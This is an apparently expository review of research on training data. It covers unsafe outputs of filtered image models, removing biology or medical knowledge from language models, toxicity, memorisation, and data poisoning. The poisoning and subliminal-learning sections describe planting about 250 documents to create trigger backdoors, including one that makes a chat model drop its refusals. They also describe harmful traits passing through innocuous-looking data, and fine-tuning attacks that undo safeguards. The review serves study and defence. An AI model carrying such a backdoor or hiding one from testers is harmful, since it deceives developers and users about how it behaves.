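Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP reduced unsafe outputs more than filtering the training images did, and doing both reduced them further. Even then, nearly one generated image in ten was unsafe. An attempt to find a single "unsafe" direction in T5-Gemma's representations and subtract it from each prompt did not lower the rate.

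The differences between categories fit fairly well with the idea that models can compose harmful images from harmless elements. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase between the filtered and original corpora. Nudity made up 27.9% of the images and accounted for 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with contamination. A model may need examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can depict humiliation by arranging ordinary people in a certain way. Classifier errors may also be part of the reason. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared automated moderation tools with human judgements and found that the tools missed many harmful images and were especially weak on hate and stereotypes.

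Composition may not be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, training used other pretrained vision networks, such as DINOv2, to assess the model's pictures, and the team had not filtered the images those networks learned from. Some knowledge of unsafe content could have entered that way. Second, the classifiers seem to react to poor image quality. A quarter of the way through training, the filtered model scored 33.5%, about twice its final rate of 16.6%. Its pictures were still rough then, and LlavaGuard may have misclassified distorted bodies as injuries. Similar errors could account for some of the final rate.

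Most of the prompts that contribute to the floor produce unsafe images only some of the time. When the team ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the filtered model, 57% never produced an unsafe image and 2% did so every time. For the remaining 40% or so, the result depended on the random noise that the picture started from. A user who keeps retrying will therefore get an unsafe image from many more prompts than a single attempt at each would suggest.

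Filtering can still be worthwhile. The models trained on the filtered and original images scored about the same on standard measures of image quality, although this comparison only tested the removal of about one image in 80.

### Fine-tuning and newer models

Because developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, the team fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Every model became less safe. The unsafe output rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original corpus, so the benefit of filtering shrank from about 4 percentage points to 1.3. SafeCLIP remained more effective in a separate, shorter test, where the filtered model's rate doubled to 18.6% but was still about 6 points below the rate with T5-Gemma.

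Friedrich and colleagues think fine-tuning may have made the pictures more realistic, so that more of them clearly showed what an adversarial prompt had asked for. They suggest that something similar could explain why newer open-weight models tended to have more of their images flagged. Across 17 such models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of images that LlavaGuard flagged on the same test prompts rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. The share flagged for hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while the share flagged for nudity stayed flat.

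Rising realism is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the half-trained model, whose rough pictures scored worse than its finished ones. The flat line for nudity could mean that developers filtered sexual images and left other categories alone, but the 17 models differ in too many ways to establish this. Size alone does not seem to be responsible. When the team tripled PRX to 3.6 billion weights, the rates barely changed, at 16.3% for the filtered corpus and 19.7% for the original. The team did not test whether these results hold for model designs other than PRX.

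### Mickey Mouse in licensed photographs

A similar question about copyright is whether training a model only on licensed images prevents infringing outputs. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name only on Creative Commons images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, leaving out those whose licences forbid adaptations. If licensed data prevented such outputs, the model should be unable to draw characters whose owners never licensed them.

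However, it can draw them. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) gave one version of the model prompts such as "Spider Man" and "Mickey Mouse" and got recognisable pictures of both, as they did for Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob. They published only a few images of each character, and the settings varied between pictures, so it is unclear how often this happens.

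Alkhatib and colleagues present this as evidence that a model can reproduce protected characters without copyrighted images of them in its training data. But the characters did appear in that data. Next to the generated pictures, they print a "dataset instance" of each character, and those of SpongeBob and Iron Man have censor bars, presumably to hide a real person's face. They suggest that the model generalised from licensed images that show some of the characters' features.

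*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the CommonCanvas model's Mickey Mouse to personal photographs, such as those taken at Disney World. A visitor who photographs a costumed Mickey can license the photograph, but not Disney's character. The corpus can therefore contain Mickey even if it has no unlicensed copies of Disney's own artwork. This makes CommonCanvas weak evidence for composition, because its model did not have to invent the character from unrelated parts.

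In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artistic style. They counted the training images for each of hundreds of people and styles, and found that the model's imitations improved sharply at between 200 and 600 images. They did not test cartoon characters, and they compared different people within existing models instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person. But if the threshold for characters is similar, a few hundred holiday snaps showing a character, among tens of millions of photographs, could be enough for a model to imitate it.

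These numbers are also relevant to Thiel's question. In the 2.3 billion images used for the older Stable Diffusion models, 600 pictures are about 0.00003% of the total, close to LAION's estimate for abuse material. Pictures of a specific, named subject can evidently affect a model even when they make up that small a share. The comparison doesn't prove that abuse images had an effect, because they have varied captions and aren't of a single named subject, but their rarity alone is not a reason to assume they had none.

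The training pictures do not fully explain how CommonCanvas connects characters with their names. Most of the Flickr images had no usable captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues generated new ones with BLIP-2, a captioning model trained on LAION data. They expected these captions to omit characters' names, as when BLIP-2 described a Creative Commons picture of Snoopy from Wikipedia as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". If every caption were like this, prompting with a character's name should not work well. Perhaps BLIP-2 sometimes included the names, or the text encoder, which was also trained on LAION captions, linked them to descriptions of the characters. In either case, knowledge from an unlicensed corpus entered the model through a component trained on it. Searching the captions for "Mickey Mouse" would help to tell which explanation is right.

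Training an image model on licensed photographs seems to help it avoid copying characters. When Gokaslan and colleagues asked for Elsa from *Frozen*, Stable Diffusion 2 drew her recognisably, but a small CommonCanvas model trained on licensed photographs did not. With indirect prompts, such as one for a teenage wizard with round glasses, CommonCanvas still produced likenesses of famous characters, though less close ones than Stable Diffusion 2. The people who uploaded the photographs gave permission for their use, but a photograph's licence can't provide permission from whoever owns a character shown in it.

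It would be hard to define which images further filtering should remove. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man would leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes in the training data, while removing everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would deprive the model of far more than one character.

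## Experiments that remove or plant text in a language model's training data

Image models trained on filtered data still produced some unsafe pictures. Technical knowledge may be easier to keep out of a model, because a laboratory protocol is much harder to assemble from harmless parts than a violent scene is. Several teams have tested this by training language models from scratch with certain text removed. Others have planted text in the training data to find out how little of it can change a model.

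### Removing documents about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted a safeguard for open-weight models that users could not easily remove by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The team therefore tried to prevent a model from learning hazardous biology in the first place.

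The researchers used WMDP-Bio as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. It is a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects close to biological weapons, such as modifying viruses, and it comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects. A language model extracted key terms from these documents, and software then searched the whole training corpus for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier estimated whether each of the others was really about the unwanted subjects. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

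The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For another, they filtered the same way for most of the training but used the classifier in a short final phase with higher-quality text, which roughly halved the number of documents removed in that phase.

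Multiple-choice questions contain hints, which made the models' knowledge hard to measure. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without the other options present. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

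On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering suppressed the knowledge less than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. But it leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The team then fine-tuned the models on the biology documents themselves, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with any other safeguard tested.

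Even so, the attack needed little computing power, taking about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would have more trouble finding good data. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That difficulty would protect a model only until somebody shared such a collection.

Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the missing facts. The team had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the relevant abstract with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. That is true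 when a single abstract contains the answer, but less reassuring if a model can search for many papers and combine them.

The team also added false biology to the training data, hoping to confuse the models further. This did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models picked up enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

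A document filter keeps or drops a whole page, even if only one paragraph is unwanted. But models can learn from short passages, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

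They tested two methods. In loss masking, the model can read medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also hides those tokens from the model. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with unfiltered ones that predicted medical text equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

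The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the slowdown increased with size. For the largest model, it was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The largest token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

This number may overstate the effect in practice. A model's loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a moderate difference in loss can correspond to an enormous ratio of computation. The number also depends on how well a model predicts medical words, which is exactly what the filter prevents it from being trained to do. Exam questions are a fairer test, and on two medical exams both kinds of filtering brought the largest model's scores close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered its scores in biology but not in other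 subjects. When asked open-ended health questions, the token-filtered models gave answers such as one beginning "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another AI model rated their answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness.

Token filtering depends on a classifier that can identify medical words in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by setting the filter to remove far more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. Larger models were less affected because they could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text.

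The classifier trained nearly as well on labels for whole sentences or documents as on labels for each token, so a developer doesn't need perfect annotations. But random errors are probably less harmful than systematic ones. A classifier that misses an entire branch of a subject would leave a coherent body of knowledge in the corpus, and flipping labels at random does not simulate that.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse medical questions when medical text has been filtered out of its training data. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

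The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This fits their finding that the filtered models could recognise medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all requests about the missing subject, but would struggle to make it refuse only some of them.

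### Using the excluded text

Developers normally discard what a filter removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead used some of it to train the model in the opposite direction. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the correct next token of a medical document less likely instead of likelier. In simplified form, with weights $\theta$, step size $\eta$ and suppression strength $c$, the two updates are

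$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}$$

where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The filter removed the most medical 20% of the corpus, and the suppression steps used only the most medical 5%.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted how many tokens it took to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They compared DETER with both kinds of filtering and with RMU, a method that suppresses a subject after pretraining. The results for models with about a billion weights were:

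| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 20 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, from about three times as many tokens as document filtering for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. It did some damage to the models' performance on biology, though less than token filtering did at the largest size. The method also depends on the classifier's quality. If the classifier mistakes a harmless document for a medical one, the model may train against that document rather than just miss it.

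Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. The first row of the table also seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training, probably because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests on medical questions, the DETER model still did worse than the document-filtered one at the end of the attack, but no worse than the token-filtered one. The 20-fold figure is therefore good evidence that suppression slows relearning, but not that specific facts take 20 times longer to relearn.

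### Whether removing toxic text backfires

These results favour removing unwanted text, but they concern scientific subjects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about abusive language. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

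They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. They also fine-tuned the models, either on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. An automated tool rated the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. These are the ratings for one of two sets of test prompts:

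| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few examples of abuse represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing it either does little or damages something else. With more examples, they think, the model forms a more distinct concept of toxicity, which is easier to suppress. In support of this, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity detected toxic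 text slightly better in a model trained with 25% 4chan data.

The size of the benefit depends on the treatment. With fine-tuning on good answers, a very common method, the benefit was less than two points. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text much more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model, so comparing those two is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the prompts in the table (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on the other set (14.3 against 13.3).

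Li and colleagues also tested whether automated attacks could get the models to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With so few prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that filtering alone could make a model less safe. They rated web pages for safety and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections. They then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests, after which the models complied with almost none. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again. The model pretrained on unfiltered pages now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest pages complied with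 43.8%.

The increase of five points is weak evidence by itself, because models trained repeatedly on the same filtered pictures in the image experiments varied by more than that. Keeping only the safest pages also removed factual material, so the two models differed in more than their exposure to harmful text. The texts Maini and colleagues added afterwards had a clearer effect. They had another model rewrite moderately unsafe pages with explanations, for example turning a web page about lynching postcards into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Adding these texts reduced compliance to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such requests are harmful to 20.0%.

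### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for behaviour?

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that both sets of results can be right. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot use it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are general tendencies that do not depend on particular facts. On this view, filtering should work well against harms that require scientific knowledge, but a model may need examples of toxicity and of compliance with harmful requests to learn to avoid them.

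When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models, those trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than those trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford note that the words of an insult will appear elsewhere in a model's training data even if the insult itself does not, whereas much medical vocabulary appears only in medical text. The same reasoning suggests that filtering should be better at keeping a person's home address out of a model than at preventing the model from generating threats against that person.

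But the studies measured different things. In Li's experiment, removing toxic text made the model less toxic if it was left untreated, but made later treatment less effective. O'Brien and colleagues mainly measured whether a model could answer questions, and did not give their models the usual chat training. Their success at removing knowledge therefore does not show that a filtered model is as easy to control as an unfiltered one.

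Rathi and Radford tested how filtering a body of knowledge out of the training data affects control of the model. Removing tokens made it easier to teach the model to refuse, while removing whole documents made it refuse indiscriminately. If only the distinction between knowledge and behaviour mattered, both methods should have left the model at least as easy to control, so the precision of the filter evidently matters too.

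None of these teams removed both a scientific subject and abusive language from the same model's training data and tested the two removals the same way. Until someone does, it is reasonable to use the proposed distinction to predict what filtering can remove, but not how the model will respond to later training.

### How few planted documents are enough

The filters in these experiments look for a known subject or tone. Someone who wants to tamper with a model can plant text that such filters would not flag. In one common form of data poisoning, the attacker creates a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

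*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, an effect that is harmless and easy to measure.

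The backdoor worked at every model size tested when 250 documents were planted, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the other documents were about as long as the planted ones, an auditor who read 100,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one planted document.

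In the image experiments, by contrast, the proportion of unsafe pictures seemed to matter more than their number. This difference may be because a trigger, like a famous phrase that a model memorises, has no competing examples. Many related images influence how a model responds to a request for a violent picture, but a rare trigger phrase may appear only in the planted documents, so adding clean text does little to counteract their effect.

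The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of planted examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave similar results.

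Souly and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack on a realistic product or test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the full fine-tuning that developers apply before release. Earlier studies disagree about whether it would. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour might take more than 250 documents to teach.

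Planting this many documents seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for their largest model.

The result also matters for filters that remove dangerous knowledge. No filter catches everything, and Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through. A skill is harder to learn than a response to one phrase, so 250 is not an estimate of how many documents would have to get past a filter to teach one.

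### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Training data can change a model's behaviour even if nobody planted anything and every item looks harmless. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that does not mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Their study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with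 Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also used teacher models that behaved harmfully. According to Nature Asia (2026), students trained on those teachers' numbers produced harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Nature Asia also reports that the researchers listed the simplicity of traits such as a fondness for cats as a limitation.

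The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher is then changed slightly, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction. The student becomes more like the teacher in general, including in ways unrelated to numbers.

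Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In one experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the system prompt was the same as in training. Without it, the share was 12.9%. They conclude that the effect is a by-product of LoRA and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

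Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this conclusion is too strong. They observed the effect when fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia, a small open model, and also between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. In each case they compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher, and counted how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal.

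When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their typical gain in probability was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a typical gain of less than one point. Between models of different designs, 14% passed, with a gain of 2.5 points. Both of these shares are well above chance, but the gains are small. Tang and colleagues also tried many training settings to see whether transfer was possible at all, so the results don't show how often it happens in normal development. Some settings that increased transfer also made the student worse at language.

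It is still unclear how the numbers carry the preference. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but at most 36% in another model, OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns an internal shift like the one the teacher's instruction causes.

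A filter that searches for animal words will find nothing in such lists. A developer who had an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare its numbers with those in the lists, but would still not know which trait the difference represented.

Filters may not help with ordinary prose either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a study in which traits passed between models of different designs through natural language. Even Maini's remedy for unsafe behaviour included more than 100 billion tokens written by other models.

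### What provenance records can add

Filters examine only an item's content, so they can't catch a planted page that looks the same as an innocent one, or numbers from a biased teacher model that look like any others. The useful information is who made the item, when, and with what, which only a provenance record can provide before training.

A gibberish filter might have caught the documents that Souly and colleagues planted in their pretraining experiment. But an attacker can choose a less conspicuous method. Souly and colleagues cite one that taught a model responses that never appeared in its training data. Developers can also look for backdoors in the finished model or continue training it on clean text. These methods do not require provenance records, but they do not identify the data that caused the problem, and a search for backdoors may miss the trigger.

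With good records, a developer can leave out web pages from unknown contributors or hold recent changes for review. A fingerprint of each file, taken when it was first indexed, would show whether someone had replaced it since. If the developer later finds a backdoor, it can find everything else from the same source and remove it before training the next model.

For synthetic data, the record should identify the model that generated the data (the teacher), the instructions the teacher received and the model it was based on. A developer could then avoid training a student model on data from a related, biased teacher, where the risk of subliminal learning seems highest. Testing the teacher's behaviour does not always show how much bias it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers were about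 equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the end passed on much more of it. The record should therefore also cover the teacher's own training data.

Provenance records cannot prove that data is safe. A trusted contractor may plant examples, and a respected website may publish a malicious edit before anyone notices. A developer cannot find that edit from a record that lists only "Wikipedia". The record would also need the page version and download time.

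## Measurements of how much training text models memorise and reproduce

A developer that has lost track of its training data can sometimes recover part of it from the model, because models reproduce some of the text they were trained on. Outsiders can try this too, and such reproductions are a recurring issue in copyright lawsuits. They are hard to distinguish from good predictions, because a model that predicts text well will sometimes output a sentence word for word even if the sentence was never in its training data.

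*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts an item as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Extraction is narrower, because it requires a user to make the model output the copy. A memorised text is therefore in the weights even if no user ever extracts it. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that it is unsettled whether this makes the weights themselves a copy in the legal sense.

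### Why models memorise some texts

For most text, a model can rely heavily on general patterns of language to predict the next token. These patterns help little with the digits of a phone number or the exact wording of a novel, which a model can predict well only by encoding them. A rare item of this kind has few competing examples, but training on it once usually changes the weights only slightly.

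Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Software licences appear verbatim on a huge number of web pages, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a partly trained version of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, could complete passages from many of them word for word. Famous books also recur in training data because people quote them and post copies.

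Larger models memorise more of their training text. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The smallest, with about 350 million weights, could complete 76,648 passages word for word, and a model eight times larger could complete 175,813. Size and repetition only partly explain memorisation, and researchers do not fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another.

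### The probability of a passage

Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to the successive tokens of a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. For a prompt $x$ and a passage of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of a passage's 50 tokens, it will produce the passage word for word in about 61% of attempts ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). At 0.9 per token, it will do so in about one attempt in 200, and at 0.5 per token, in about one in a quadrillion.

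Ordinary prose nearly always allows several plausible next words, so a model is unlikely to give the actual next word a probability of 0.9 fifty times in a row unless it has memorised the passage. Anyone who has the weights can calculate these probabilities by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text.

### What the standard test misses

In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, prompt the model with the first 50, and compare its next 50 with the original. The model picks the likeliest token at each step, and only an exact match counts. Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes this as the field's minimum for claiming extraction. (A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, led or co-led much of the research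 on memorised books.)

The standard test misses passages that a model would often reproduce in normal use, when it picks tokens partly at random. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted an early Llama model with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model chose the most likely token at each step, its continuation differed slightly from the book, so the standard test would not count the text as reproduced. But the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, and a 36% chance of producing either that text or one of two slightly altered versions.

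One method measures near-verbatim memorisation by adding up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original. Checking every continuation is impossible, since there are over a trillion ways to change at most two tokens out of 50. The method instead searches for the likeliest continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough, which gives a lower bound on the total. On Wikipedia text, including near-copies raised the measured share of passages that the largest OLMo 2 model would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1% from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages in the experiments, the exact wording had no chance of appearing, but a near-copy had a probability above 85%.

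### Comparing training text with new text

Tests can also overstate memorisation. A chatbot will repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* if the prompt contains the line and an instruction to repeat it, but this doesn't show what was in its training data. Less obvious versions of this mistake appear in research. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and counts the quotation as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the quotation.

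Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this on Llama 2, an older Meta model, with a slightly looser criterion for success. It worked for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Meta trained the model.

Their solution is a matched comparison, which applies the same test to training passages and to similar passages that the model cannot have memorised, called controls. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the end of OLMo 2's training data in December 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage gets a score, such as its probability after a 50-token prompt. With $N$ controls, the p-value of a passage is

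$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

The added 1 in the numerator stands for the passage itself. If four of the 5,000 controls score at least as high as a training passage, its p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A researcher who flags only passages with a p-value of 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most about one in 1,000 unmemorised passages, provided that the controls are a good match.

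The team first counted exact matches with likeliest-token generation, using continuations of 10 and 50 tokens:

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls | False positives as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 377 of the 5,000 training passages, but about 92 matches would be expected from predictability alone. An experiment without controls would have counted all 377 as memorised. The comparison doesn't show which matches were due to predictability. At 50 tokens, the estimated false-positive rate of 5% is too high because it is based on a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

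Longer passages produce far fewer exact matches, but they reveal more memorisation when the test uses probabilities instead. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the team had to require a probability above 0.95 for 10 tokens, but only above 0.0000089 for 50. After subtracting the false positives, it estimated that the model had memorised at least 1.06% of the passages by the 10-token test and 2.64% by the 50-token test.

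Good controls are hard to find. New Wikipedia entries sometimes reuse old text, which raises the threshold for counting a passage as memorised and hides some real memorisation. If the controls are less predictable than the training passages for some other reason, the threshold is too low, and some passages are wrongly counted as memorised. A passage that falls below the threshold may still be stored in the weights, because the model might reproduce it when given a different prompt.

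### Matches of five words

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that the matches counted can be too short, since the figure includes any run of five words that also appears somewhere in the book. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, and pooled all the matches.

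The prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which often used phrases from the book. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more between the prompts and the matches, but Cooper argues that some leakage probably remained. The researchers did not report running the same procedure on books outside the training data.

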